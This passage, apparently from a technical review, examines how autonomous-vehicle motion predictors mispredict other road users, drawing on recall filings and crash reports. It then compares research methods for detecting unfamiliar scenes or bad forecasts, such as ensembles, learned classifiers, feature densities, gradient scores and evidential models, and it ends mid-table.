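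The mismatch could have served as a warning because it began before contact and persisted. The two vehicles were moving in the same direction at similar speeds, so the first car may also have had time to make several wrong forecasts. The second collision came minutes later, so a message from the first car could have reached the second in time if something had linked the first contact to a bad forecast. The second collision also shows why cars that share a predictor are a poor check on one another, because the same strange input can mislead all of them.

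### When the expected danger did not come

In those three crashes, the car did too little, too late. Other filings describe cars that reacted to a movement that never happened.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) covers a crash on 3 June 2022, when a driverless car was turning left across oncoming traffic. An oncoming vehicle was travelling at about 40 mph in a right-turn and bus lane with a 25 mph limit. The software predicted that it would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and a safety feature braked hard. The other driver instead left the turn lane, went straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear side. Cruise admits that its software may not have predicted the sudden change of path correctly or reacted to it well enough, so the fault lies with both prediction and planning. Cruise also argues that the car chose the less dangerous of two options, and the police put most of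 the blame on the speeding driver.

The driver's speed was a sign that the forecast might be wrong, even though most drivers in a right-turn lane do turn right. Taking a bend with a radius of 15 metres at 40 mph would require a sideways acceleration of about 21 m/s², more than twice what ordinary tyres can provide. The driver therefore had to slow down a lot before turning, and each moment without braking made the turn less likely. The filing does not give the vehicle's distance from the junction, so we don't know how long this warning lasted. Cruise stopped making such turns until it had installed new software, which it says would have chosen a path that avoided the crash.

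The clearest recent case is a collision in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025 between a passenger car and an empty robotaxi from Zoox, which Amazon owns. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a car that creeps out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. At speeds above 40 mph, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane. According to Claims Journal (2025), the robotaxi slowed and steered right because its software predicted the car would keep going, but the driver had stopped to yield.

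This is the same kind of ambiguity as with the driver waiting to turn left. Because the forecast was confident, a monitor that relied on the predictor's uncertainty estimate would probably have missed the error. The other car's slowing was a better signal, but it may have come very late. At 40 mph, a vehicle that brakes at 7 m/s², the limit in Uber's test car, needs about 23 metres to stop, a distance it would otherwise cover in 1.3 seconds. Zoox does not say when the other car stopped. The company suspended driverless operations, found through simulation and analysis that the problem arose only above 40 mph, and had updated all 270 vehicles by 17 April.

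Zoox's chronology for another recall in 2025 describes a weaker case. A year earlier in San Francisco, a motorcycle approached quickly from behind and crossed from one side of the lane to the other. The software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked unnecessarily hard, and the motorcycle ran into the back of the vehicle. The error was at least partly in the forecast, but the chronology's wording does not separate the forecast from the decision to brake. These cases matter for monitor design because an alarm that always triggers hard braking can cause a crash.

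Several other recalls from 2025 and 2026 concern problems other than mispredicted road users. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* covers a failure to detect a person lying right beside the vehicle, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers heavy smoke. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* was filed after a car encountered a flooded road. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* is the closest to a misprediction because it describes "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence", but these are the vehicle's own movements, not forecasts of anyone else's.

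### What the records leave out

Official records can establish that a wrong forecast contributed to a particular collision, but they cannot show how often forecasts are wrong. If the other driver adjusts, or the planner has left enough room, a wrong forecast causes no crash and usually leaves no public record. Recall sizes do not measure how often forecasts are wrong either. The 444 vehicles in Waymo's recall, for example, were those running the affected software, whether or not each had made a wrong forecast.

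Cruise reported one such collision in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic. With only one event, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about one in 22,000 to one in 4.9 million, even if all those turns were comparable and independent. This rate covers only collisions, and silent mispredictions could be far more common.

The documents also differ greatly in detail. The NTSB obtained Uber's recorded data and published the system's changing labels and forecasts, timed to a tenth of a second. The recall filings usually contain a few paragraphs of the company's own account. In Waymo's filing, the cause of the defect is marked as not reported, and the decision to file is dated ten months before the collisions, evidently by mistake, as the year should be 2024. None of the filings includes the probabilities that the predictor gave to different paths, so outsiders can't replay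 these cases to test a detector.

A company's statement that it has fixed a problem is also weaker evidence than independent testing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that moved off while a school bus was still signalling them to stop, and says all the cars had received an update. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator later began to examine whether the fix had worked, and said most of the reported incidents happened after the date by which Waymo had said the fix was fully installed. Misprediction was not the stated problem in that recall, but the fixes in the earlier cases of the bus, the pickup and the creeping car also rely on the companies' own tests.

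The warning signs may look more useful in hindsight than they are. Labels presumably also flicker, buses hide their front sections and cars creep out of driveways in many scenes that end harmlessly. The records leave out those scenes, so they can suggest signals for a monitor but can't be used to estimate its false-positive rate.

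## Which warning signs worked when four were tested on one predictor?

To find out how often a warning sign raises false alarms, researchers have to run several detectors on the same forecasts, including the many that turn out fine. Sun and colleagues, who gave the brake-light example, did this in 2021. They used a learned predictor for common situations and compared four ways of deciding when to switch to a planning-based predictor, which assumes that people pursue goals such as making progress and avoiding collisions.

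### The two predictors

Both predictors used four-second excerpts of real traffic from the INTERACTION dataset. The first second (10 steps) was the history, and the remaining three seconds (30 steps) were the future to predict. They also received the route the vehicle would follow, such as its exit from a roundabout, but not its future speed.

The learned predictor was an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary. It combined the summaries of nearby vehicles and output a single bell curve for the position at each future step, so it couldn't assign separate probabilities to "stays" and "turns".

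The planning-based predictor gives each possible path a cost and treats cheaper paths as more likely:

P(path) ∝ exp(−β × cost), where cost = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + …

Each f measures something that drivers presumably want to avoid, each θ is the weight on it, and β sets how reliably people choose cheap paths. The features penalise:

- driving faster or slower than the speed limit
- keeping a different gap to the vehicle ahead than a standard car-following formula recommends
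- strong acceleration, and abrupt changes in acceleration
- being close to other vehicles
- being far from a short-term goal, which is the next stop sign if one is coming up, and otherwise the point the car would reach at the speed limit

The penalty for closeness falls quickly with distance. If the car is 4.5 metres long, another vehicle whose centre is 4.5 metres further along the lane adds e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 to the penalty at each step. At 9 metres, it adds e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.02.

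The weights come from inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with behaviour and finds a goal that would explain it. Training adjusts the weights until the recorded paths have a high probability compared with the alternatives. If drivers rarely brake hard, for example, training raises the weight on acceleration. To make a forecast, the software searches for a low-cost path. Since the cost depends on where the other vehicles will be, the software starts with the most distant one, which it assumes will hold its speed, and works inwards to the vehicle of interest.

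This predictor can forecast braking at a stop sign before any brake light comes on, but it makes mistakes wherever its cost function is wrong. For example, people may worry more about hitting something in front of them than beside them, and they misjudge risks. The search can also settle on an unnatural path when a better one exists. Finally, the predictor can't leave the route it is given, although the LSTM could. Some recordings came with the wrong route, and the predictor followed it anyway, as it would follow a mistake in a map.

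### The four switches

The researchers built the ensemble switch from five LSTMs with the same design and training data, but different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. They computed the variance of the five predicted end points along each coordinate and switched predictors when the larger of the two variances exceeded a threshold.

Another switch was the discriminator from a trained generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator produces fake data and a discriminator learns to tell it from real data. This GAN used only the vehicle's past motion, not the rest of the scene, because realistic scenes are hard to generate. When the discriminator classed a motion history as fake, the system switched to the planning-based predictor.

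The classifier learned to detect bad forecasts from the input and the LSTM's forecast. Its training examples were forecasts the LSTM made on the data it had been trained on. A forecast counted as bad if its ADE was more than two standard deviations above the mean. The forecasts needed no human labelling because the recordings include what happened next.

The online check compared the forecast with the vehicle's actual motion after 5 or 30 steps (half a second or three seconds) and switched if that motion was too unlikely under the forecast.

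None of the switches had access to data from the changed conditions in which the researchers tested them.

### Results under three kinds of change

In the test with new exits, the training data consisted of 1,948 examples of vehicles leaving a roundabout by the same exit lane, and the test data included every exit. In the test with new maps, both predictors trained on 39,764 examples from that location, covering all its exits, and then made forecasts for other locations. In the test with noisy histories, the researchers trained on all the maps and then added random errors to the observed positions, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If those figures are in metres and the errors are independent from step to step, a speed computed from two successive positions would typically be off by about 1.4 m/s along each axis.

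All three tests change the predictor's inputs. Drivers at another junction may also behave differently, but none of the tests changes only how people respond to a familiar scene.

The table gives the ADE in metres, first on familiar data and then after the change.

| Method | New exits | New maps | Noisy histories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM only | 0.527 → 2.965 | 0.367 → 1.691 | 0.356 → 7.086 |
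| Planning-based only | 0.721 → 0.80 | 0.822 → 1.063 | 0.819 → 1.043 |
| Ensemble switch | 0.546 → 1.270 | 0.389 → 0.937 | 0.390 → 2.269 |
| GAN switch | 0.519 → 0.912 | not reported | 0.356 → 1.465 |
| Classifier switch | 0.538 → 0.680 | 0.372 → 0.742 | 0.349 → 1.059 |
| 30-step check | 0.418 → 0.616 | 0.328 → 0.644 | 0.295 → 0.902 |
| 5-step check | 0.489 → 0.824 | 0.348 → 0.846 | 0.319 → 1.521 |

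The LSTM's error grew by a factor of 4.6 to 20, while the planning-based predictor's error rose by 11% to 29%. After the change, the LSTM sometimes predicted a sharp turn towards the exit it had trained on, or a path through obstacles.

Every switch made the LSTM's error much smaller, but that is easy to do. On new exits, only the classifier and the 30-step check did better than using the planning-based predictor all the time. With noisy histories, only the 30-step check did better, although the classifier came very close. On new maps, all the switches in the table beat both predictors.

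Using the planning-based predictor all the time would make predictions worse in ordinary traffic, where its error was 37% higher than the LSTM's in the first test. Using the classifier to switch between the two predictors added very little error there. If a share p of all scenes resembles the new exits, the average error is 0.527 + 2.438p for the LSTM alone and 0.538 + 0.143p with the classifier switch. The switch therefore has the lower average error once p exceeds about 0.5%, or one scene in 200. Below that, it makes the average slightly worse, though it may still be worthwhile if the errors it prevents are dangerous.

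The paper also reports how accurately each switch identified the LSTM's large errors, but these percentages are hard to interpret. At most a fifth of any set of numbers can lie two or more standard deviations above the mean, so if accuracy uses the same cut-off as the classifier's training labels, a switch that never raises an alarm would be right at least 80% of the time on the training data. On familiar exits, the ensemble was right 81.8% of the time and the GAN 75.1%. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. On the same exits, the 5-step check was only 68.3% accurate but had a lower ADE than the classifier, which was 85% accurate. This is presumably because many of the check's needless switches replaced one decent forecast with another.

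### Why five networks made the same mistake

The networks in an ensemble are supposed to give similar forecasts in familiar scenes, where the training data determine the forecast, and different ones in unfamiliar scenes, where they don't. In the test with new exits, the networks often gave similar forecasts that were wrong. If five networks predict end points at 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 metres along one axis and the car ends up at 20 metres, the variance is 0.02 m², while the error is about 10 metres.

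Sun and colleagues suspect that gradient descent tends to reach similar solutions from different starting points. The five networks also shared a design and a dataset, so they could all learn that cars leave by the one exit in the training data. The ensemble did catch the largest errors on familiar data. Its results depended heavily on how the researchers measured disagreement, and they encourage others to try different measures and more varied networks. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this simple ensemble than against ensembles in general.

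The GAN had a different weakness. Two cars approaching a roundabout can move the same way for a second and then take different exits, so their histories may look equally normal.

### Why a classifier trained on familiar data still worked

The classifier worked on new exits and maps even though it was trained only on familiar ones. The researchers think this is because the LSTM already made enough errors on its training data, such as those at stop signs, for the classifier to learn general signs of a bad forecast, like a path that leaves the road. These signs also apply at a new roundabout. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, for example by removing the forecast from the classifier's input.

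If that is right, the classifier will miss forecasts that are plausible but wrong, a limit the paper acknowledges. A forecast that the driver waiting to turn left will stay put breaks no traffic rule and doesn't leave the road. The same is true of the Las Vegas robotaxi's forecast that a car creeping out of a driveway would continue. The method also needs a predictor that fails on its own training data, since a larger network that fits those data almost perfectly would leave the classifier few bad examples to learn from.

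### Three seconds is too long to wait

The 30-step check identified the LSTM's large errors with 100% accuracy in all three tests, but the forecast also covered 30 steps, so its error was already known by the time the check was complete. The check's ADE is therefore more useful as an estimate of what a nearly perfect switch between the LSTM and the planning-based predictor could achieve. Compared with that estimate, the classifier achieved about 65% of the possible improvement over the planning-based predictor on new exits and 77% on new maps, without any delay.

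In the Tempe crash, full braking had to begin within 3.5 seconds of the first detection. A check that needs one second of history and then three seconds of observation would have finished half a second too late.

The 5-step check would have finished in time, but half a second is often too short to show much. If the waiting car accelerates at 2 m/s², it moves 9 metres in three seconds but only 25 centimetres in the first half second, which is hard to distinguish from measurement error. Sun and colleagues recommend such a check for every system, but only as a backup to something faster. Later methods accumulate the errors of successive forecasts instead of waiting a fixed time. Guo and Su report shorter delays and fewer false alarms with one of these methods in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

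### How much depends on the setup

The two predictors were basic even for 2021, as the researchers acknowledge. They argue that better networks will lower the error but probably won't remove the problem of rare and unfamiliar situations.

Knowing the route in advance matters more. It removes much of the uncertainty about where a driver is going, and it particularly helps the planning-based predictor, which can't leave its route. A real car would have to predict which exit a driver will take, and if that prediction were wrong, the planning-based forecast would follow the wrong road.

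The changes between training and testing were also artificial, since no company would train on only one exit of a roundabout. The researchers chose them partly because they had no good way to sort real scenes into common and unusual ones. They point out that they could have used such a method as the switch.

No planner used the forecasts, so the experiment can't show whether a lower ADE would have made driving safer. Farid and colleagues address this with a detector that raises an alarm only when a wrong forecast harms the car's plan.

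### Ensembles and learned switches on newer predictors

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison in *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* with MTR, a predictor that *SafeShift* also tested. They trained it on Waymo's data and tested it on Argoverse, then did the reverse. They tested two ways of switching between MTR and a constant-velocity fallback. One used the variance across three MTR networks, and the other used a learned router to choose between the two forecasts. The table gives the minADE in metres.

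| Method | Waymo to Argoverse | Argoverse to Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MTR only | 6.85 | 5.03 |
| Constant velocity only | 3.27 | 6.57 |
| Ensemble switch | 4.19 | 6.15 |
| Learned router | 3.05 | 4.41 |

In both directions, the ensemble switch did worse than the better of the two predictors used alone, while the learned router did better than either. The router gave similar results with Wayformer, another leading predictor. These results support the 2021 findings on both ensembles and learned switches.

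The router also avoids the shortage of bad examples. Li and colleagues trained it on every forecast that MTR made during its own training, including the poor early ones. It learned to judge which of two forecasts was closer to the truth, which is more useful than judging whether one is bad, because the alternative may be even worse. On familiar data, however, the router made the forecasts slightly worse. It also can only choose between the forecasts it is given. An MTR trained on Argoverse had a minADE of 0.41 m on that dataset, far below the router's 3.05 m. Differences in how the two datasets were recorded and processed may explain part of this large gap.

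Ensembles do better in *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023). The study ranked forecasts by an ensemble's uncertainty and scored how well the ranking matched the actual errors, from 0 for a random order to 1 for a perfect one. An ensemble of five GRIP+++ networks scored 0.73 at the Chinese junction where they had trained, and 0.66 and 0.62 at junctions in Bulgaria and the United States. These scores apply when the manoeuvre is known, much as the route was in 2021. On nuScenes, an ensemble of another predictor, Trajectron++, scored 0.78, although a single network already scored 0.73. For PGP, which led the nuScenes leaderboard when it came out, the ensemble scored only 0.27.

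A warning sign can rank predictions well by reliability and still be a poor way to decide when to stop trusting the predictor, because that decision needs a threshold that still works after conditions change. When Shao and colleagues had GRIP+++ predict the type of manoeuvre, its predictions were less accurate in Bulgaria than in China, but its overall uncertainty was slightly lower on average (0.299 in Bulgaria and 0.318 in China). The part of the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between the networks was higher in Bulgaria (0.100, compared with 0.068 in China).

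De Vita and colleagues (2026) compared their method with two older five-model ensembles on the Shifts dataset. The ensembles detected new cities and weather barely better than guessing, with AUROCs of 50.9% and 52.1%, but they may be better at detecting bad forecasts.

### Is the planning-based predictor a safe fallback?

*Multi-Predictor Fusion* (Veer, Sharma and Pavone, 2023) tested a planning-based predictor that had to work out the route itself. It assumed that each vehicle would follow the nearest lane, avoid collisions and obey the speed limit. On ordinary data from three datasets, its mean ADE was lower than Trajectron++'s, for example 1.82 m compared with 2.40 m on nuScenes. In 2021, the learned predictor had done better on ordinary data.

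The reversal is probably due in part to the metric, an ADE averaged over 20 sampled paths, which penalises a predictor for spreading its samples over several possible manoeuvres. When only the closest path counted, Trajectron++ was better on all three datasets. The planning-based predictor also had the higher ADE in the worst tenth of cases on two of the three, including nuScenes (5.32 m against 4.56 m), which makes it much less protective as a fallback. This predictor tended to fail when it picked the wrong lane, a mistake that the 2021 setup mostly ruled out.

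Veer and colleagues also re-tested the online check with a three-second delay. It reduced the mean ADE of Trajectron++ by about 5% on one dataset and made almost no difference on the other two. The 30-step check had cut the LSTM's error on familiar exits by 21%, but it evaluated each forecast after the outcome was known. A moving car can use that result only for its next forecast.

The paper's own method, which worked better overall, draws sample paths from both predictors and takes more from whichever has recently been more accurate. Its minADE on nuScenes was 0.54 m, compared with 0.81 m for Trajectron++ and 0.95 m for the planning-based predictor. But the share of samples from the planning-based predictor averaged 53% to 54% and rarely moved far from that, so much of the gain may come from having both kinds of path among the samples rather than from detecting failures.

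Patrikar, Veer and colleagues (2024), in *RuleFuser*, did compare an adaptive mix with a fixed one, and the adaptive mix gave a better balance of safety and accuracy. Their system plans the ego vehicle's own path and relies more on traffic rules when a scene is unlike the training data. They trained the learned planner in Boston and tested it on recordings from Singapore, where people drive on the left:

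| Planner | ADE | Collisions | Leaves the road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned | 0.76 m | 0.59% | 0.45% |
| Rule-based | 1.08 m | 0.36% | 0.01% |
| Adaptive mix | 0.96 m | 0.34% | 0.01% |

The learned planner stayed closest to what human drivers did but left the road far more often, so a switch that minimised ADE would have favoured the less safe planner. But with training in Singapore and testing in Boston, the rule-based planner collided slightly more often than the learned one (1.12% versus 1.05%). Patrikar and colleagues traced the rule-based planner's high collision rate in Boston to its own crude motion forecast, which assumed that every other vehicle would keep a constant velocity.

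## Can an unfamiliar situation be recognised before the prediction proves wrong?

A check that compares a forecast with what happens next has little evidence after half a second, and after three seconds its result may come too late. Other methods avoid this wait by computing a score from the same inputs as the forecast, at the time it is made. The learned classifier from 2021 did this too, but it needed examples of bad forecasts for training. Most of the alternatives train only on familiar driving and raise an alarm when a new scene does not resemble it. They therefore detect changes in the inputs, which may not coincide with bad forecasts.

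### When several networks judge the same plan

One early method, robust imitative planning, scores paths for the ego vehicle itself instead of forecasts of other people. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained several networks to imitate an expert driver, each on a different random resample of the same recordings. Given a scene x and a candidate path y, network k outputs qₖ(y | x), the probability density that the expert would drive that path. The warning score is the variance of the logarithm across the networks:

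u(y) = Varₖ [log qₖ(y | x)]

As with other ensembles, the values should be close together in a familiar scene and can be far apart in an unfamiliar one. The same values can also guide the choice of path, either by averaging them or by using only the lowest value for each path. Suppose three networks judge two plans for the junction with the waiting car:

| Plan | Log densities | Variance | Average | Lowest |
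| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold speed | −2, −2, −20 | 72 | −8 | −20 |
| Slow down | −9, −9, −10 | 0.2 | −9.3 | −10 |

The average favours holding speed because two networks give it a high likelihood. The worst-case rule selects slowing down because no network gives that plan a very low likelihood.

Filos and colleagues trained their networks in one town of the CARLA simulator and tested them on road layouts that town didn't have. The table shows how often the car reached its destination without a crash or a traffic violation.

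| Test | One network | Average | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unusual turns | 74% | 84% | 87% |
| Hills | 70% | 98% | 88% |
| Roundabouts | 20% | 38% | 42% |

Caution helped, but the car still failed at most roundabouts. To test the warning score, the researchers collected 50 crashes for each method and checked its value four seconds before impact. Unlike the density from a single network, the variance was a useful indicator of a coming crash. They then built a version that gets a demonstration from an expert when the variance exceeds a threshold, and learns from it. Its success rate rose with the number of demonstrations, although such a system can forget what it learned earlier.

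The variance is high only when the networks disagree, but the five networks in the 2021 comparison often agreed on the wrong exit. Resampling the data makes the networks only somewhat more varied.

### Moscow in dry weather, then everywhere else

The simulator tests used layouts chosen to be difficult. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) provides a more realistic test, with 600,000 scenes recorded by Yandex's self-driving cars in six locations. Each scene has five seconds of history and five seconds of future. The training data come only from Moscow in dry weather, so Tel Aviv, Ann Arbor, rain and snow are all new in the final test.

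They adapted robust imitative planning to forecast other vehicles, using two types of network. Forecasts were worse on the shifted scenes. For example, minADE for an ensemble of five of the simpler networks rose from 0.78 m to 1.01 m. But the uncertainty scores barely distinguished shifted scenes from familiar ones. The two ensembles from the earlier comparison had AUROCs near 50%, and the single networks did about as well (51.8% and 52.8%).

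The ensembles' results do not cleanly test disagreement between networks. A later comparison, *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023), reports that the score averaged the confidence of all the predicted paths, even for the ensembles. Malinin and colleagues suggest that the score did poorly because drivers' intentions are very uncertain in every city. Even in Moscow, for example, the forecast is uncertain when a driver at a junction might turn or go straight.

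### How common are the network's internal features?

Wiederer and colleagues looked inside the predictor instead of at its output. The first part of their network, the encoder, condenses the traffic and lanes within 50 metres of a road user into 128 numbers, called features. A second part, the decoder, turns the features into a forecast. After training both parts, the researchers left them unchanged and fitted a mixture of six bell curves to the features of the training scenes. The warning score for a new scene with features h is

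−log q(h)

where q is the density of the fitted mixture. Suppose there were only one feature, and its training values formed two equally large clusters around 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. A new scene with a value of 0 would score 1.6, and one with a value of 5 would score 13.4. Averages would miss the second scene completely, because 5 is the mean of the training values.

This score reached an AUROC of 56.8% on Shifts, and 59.3% with a variant of the predictor whose forecasts had a fixed spread. It takes only 0.05 milliseconds to compute, whereas running five predictors instead of one would take five times as long. The researchers chose the number of bell curves based on AUROC on development data that included shifted scenes, so the method was tuned partly on the kind of scene it was meant to detect.

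The score may be low partly because the predictor gets no direct information about the weather. Its inputs are the positions and motion of road users, the lanes, and details such as speed limits and traffic lights. Snow can affect these only indirectly, for example by making people drive more slowly. A quiet, straight street in Ann Arbor may also be much like one in Moscow once both are reduced to tracks and lane lines. Many scenes labelled as shifted may therefore not be unusual for the predictor. A density score also can't reflect differences that the encoder has discarded.

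### Forecasting the past

The method of De Vita and colleagues does much better on the same dataset. It assumes that an unfamiliar scene would require a larger adjustment to the network than a familiar one. The gradient of the loss measures this, because it gives how fast and in which direction the loss would change if the numbers inside the network changed slightly. However, the usual loss compares the forecast with the actual future, which is not yet known while the car is driving.

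Their solution is to forecast something that has already happened:

1. Split the observed history into two halves. In Shifts, the first has 12 positions and the second has 13.
2. Stretch the halves, by interpolation, to the lengths that the existing predictor normally receives and outputs. Both are 25 positions in Shifts.
3. Feed the first half and the surrounding scene into the predictor's encoder, whose weights stay fixed.
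4. Have a new decoder forecast the second half from the encoder's output. Like the ordinary predictor, it produces a Gaussian mixture.
5. Compute the loss L, the negative log-likelihood of the second half under this forecast.
6. Compute the gradient of L with respect to h, the numbers that enter the decoder's last layer, and take its length:

S = ‖∂L/∂h‖₂

The score measures how strongly the loss depends on h. If h had only two numbers and the gradient of the loss with respect to h were (3, 4), the score would be √(3² + 4²) = 5. The decoder's weights do not change while the car is driving.

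When the car needs a prediction, it has already observed both halves of the history, so it can compute the loss without waiting to see what happens next. Training the new decoder requires no human labels or unusual scenes, because every recording already contains the correct output. The method doesn't change the encoder or the original decoder, so the original forecasts stay the same.

The size of the loss would be a simpler score, but it reached an AUROC of only 51.0%, compared with about 71% for the gradient. A simplified case shows how the two can differ. For a single position y and a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the loss is, apart from a constant,

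L = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ

and its slope with respect to μ has the size |y − μ| / σ². If the forecast is off by 1 metre and σ is 1 metre, the loss is 0.5 and the slope is 1. If it is off by 0.49 metres and σ is 0.25 metres, the loss is again about 0.5, but the slope is almost 8. The gradient thus gives extra weight to errors in forecasts that stated little uncertainty. This may be part of the reason for its advantage, though De Vita and colleagues did not test it.

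The AUROC also depends heavily on where the gradient is measured. It was 60.2% at the encoder's output and 58.7% over all of the model's parameters, compared with 71% at the last layer. If the researchers chose the last layer because it did best on these same test scenes, the 71% is somewhat optimistic. The training task matters too, since networks that learned to reconstruct the whole history, or randomly hidden parts of it, stayed below 58% with every version of the score.

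Even an AUROC of 71% means a random familiar scene scores higher than a random shifted one 29% of the time. If many of the shifted scenes are ordinary inputs for the predictor, no score could achieve an AUROC close to 100%.

### Removing turns and fast driving from the training data

In the same paper, De Vita and colleagues used the Argoverse dataset to test changes in motion. They removed one kind of motion from the training data, trained a new predictor on the rest, and tested whether they could use the score to recognise the missing kind. They compared the score with three standard ways of finding outliers among the encoder's features.

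| Removed from training | Best standard method | Gradient score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right turns | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Left turns | 55.2% | 70.3% |
| Fast driving | 70.8% | 79.2% |

These figures are less reliable than those on Shifts. Results varied more between training runs, and the removed motions often had lower gradients than the familiar ones, the opposite of what the method assumes. An alarm for high scores would miss such cases. A high AUROC can then depend on knowing in advance that low scores indicate unfamiliar motion, which a developer without examples of the change would not know. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training did not converge properly because they had removed so much data. "Fast" meant any vehicle that ever exceeded the median speed, so that test probably removed at least half the data.

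The method also needs something unusual to have happened already. If a waiting car has stood still throughout its observed history, the method can't warn that it is about to turn, even if such turns were rare in the training data.

They also tested the score in a simple simulator, this time as a monitor of a driving policy. The test used 1,000 safe runs and 1,000 that ended in a collision, with the score taken one second before impact. The AUROC was 99.9% for merges, 96.1% for intersections and 95.8% for roundabouts. Every other method also exceeded 99% on merges, which suggests that the collisions there were easy to recognise. At intersections, the best alternative reached only 67.9%. One second is a short warning, less than half the time full braking would have needed in the Tempe crash. Computing the score took only 3 to 4 milliseconds.

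### Counting the evidence for each path

An engineer cannot tell from any of these scores what is unfamiliar about a scene. In *Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, Itkina and Kochenderfer (2022) divided the uncertainty among three possible sources: the vehicle's past behaviour, the road structure and the social context (other road users nearby).

Their predictor chooses among 64 fixed paths. For each path c, it estimates an amount of evidence:

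α_c = 1 + N_c × r(z | c)

N_c is the number of training examples in which path c was closest to what happened. Among those examples, r(z | c) is the density of internal features like those of the current scene. A path's probability is its share of the total evidence α₀, so the same numbers give both the forecast and a measure of how much data supports it.

Suppose a driver has only two possible paths, "stays" and "turns". In a familiar scene with 90 units of learned evidence for the first and 10 for the second, the α values are 91 and 11, which gives a total evidence of 102 and a forecast of 89% to 11%. If the scene's features are so rare that the learned evidence shrinks to 0.9 and 0.1, the α values are 1.9 and 1.1, which gives a total evidence of 3 and a forecast of 63% to 37%. The forecast for an undecided driver in a familiar scene might also be 63%, but with much higher total evidence.

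The predictor does this separately for the three sources and averages the results. To keep each source's features tied to that source, it also has to reconstruct the corresponding input, such as the map, from them. An alarm that relies only on the average could miss a problem with one source. If the three sources normally provide equal evidence and the other two look normal, a completely unfamiliar road lowers the average by at most a third. Monitoring each source separately would be safer.

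Itkina and Kochenderfer ran two tests on nuScenes. In one, they trained on vehicles that had moved less than 10 metres during the one-second history and tested on faster ones. In the other, they trained on Singapore scenes, which had no roundabouts or big streets, and tested on Boston scenes with roundabouts. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing unfamiliar cases from familiar ones.

| Score | Faster vehicles | New roads |
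| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain predictor's highest probability | 24% | 69% |
| Disagreement among 5 networks | 69% | 55% |
| Disagreement among 10 networks | 91% | 55% |
| Evidence, undivided | 92% | 76% |
| Evidence from three sources | 96% | 84% |

These scores are much higher than those on Shifts, but the changes were also cruder. A rule that raised an alarm at 10 metres would recognise every fast vehicle in the first test. The result is still useful because nobody gave the network that rule, and a developer can't write one for every possible change.

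Dividing the evidence by source worked only in part. Evidence from past behaviour fell sharply for faster vehicles, as it should, and evidence from the road was clearly lower for a roundabout. But evidence from the road also fell for faster vehicles. Itkina and Kochenderfer think this is because fast vehicles tend to be on different kinds of road. A simpler possible explanation is that all three parts of the network received the vehicle's speed as an input. An engineer who saw low evidence from the road could therefore blame the map when the cause was the vehicle's speed.

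### Good calibration on familiar roads may not last

A predictor is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the forecasts to which it gives a 70% probability turn out to be right. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency of correct forecasts, so 0 is ideal. The same two tests show how changed conditions affected this error.

| Predictor | Slower → faster vehicles | Familiar → new roads |
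| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 0.021 → 0.339 | 0.056 → 0.200 |
| Ten networks | 0.056 → 0.280 | 0.092 → 0.087 |
| Evidence from three sources | 0.048 → 0.053 | 0.113 → 0.102 |

The plain predictor's probabilities were off by about two percentage points on average for slower vehicles and by 34 for faster ones. The AUROC of 24% in the previous table means that its highest probability was usually larger for the faster, unfamiliar vehicles than for the slower ones, so an alarm for low confidence would have been worse than guessing at picking out the unfamiliar vehicles. Among the faster vehicles, more confident forecasts were slightly less likely to be correct.

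The evidential predictor stayed much better calibrated on faster vehicles, partly because it is designed to move towards equal probabilities for all 64 paths as the evidence disappears. Such a forecast is rarely overconfident, but it gives the planner little useful information. The extra training objectives also made the predictor slightly less accurate. Its most likely path had an ADE of 4.71 m on slower vehicles, compared with 4.33 m for the plain predictor. On new roads, the ten networks were a little better calibrated than the evidential predictor, even though their disagreement barely distinguished new roads from familiar ones.

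These results come from one older predictor and one dataset, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems. They still show that passing a calibration test on familiar data doesn't guarantee calibrated forecasts elsewhere.

### A new city is not the same as a bad forecast

Because a predictor can succeed on scenes unlike its training data and fail on familiar ones, Malinin and colleagues propose judging uncertainty scores with an error-retention curve. The curve starts at the average error of all forecasts and shows how that average falls as forecasts are replaced one by one with the true paths, starting with the most uncertain. A smaller area under the curve is better.

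Suppose four forecasts have errors of 4, 2, 1 and 1 metres. If the uncertainty ranks them correctly, the average falls from 2 metres to 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, for an area of 0.69. If the ranking is exactly backwards, the average falls to 1.75, 1.5, 1 and 0, for an area of 1.31. A random order gives 1.0 on average. The area also depends on how accurate the predictor is, so scores are easiest to interpret when they all come from the same predictor.

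Wiederer and colleagues made such a comparison on Shifts. In addition to the feature density, they trained a small network to estimate the error of each forecast from the encoder's features, using only errors on the Moscow training scenes. All the scores in the table, including these two, use the same predictor. The error is the ADE of all the predicted paths, weighted by their probabilities.

| Score | AUROC for shifted scenes | Area under error-retention curve |
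| --- | --- | --- |
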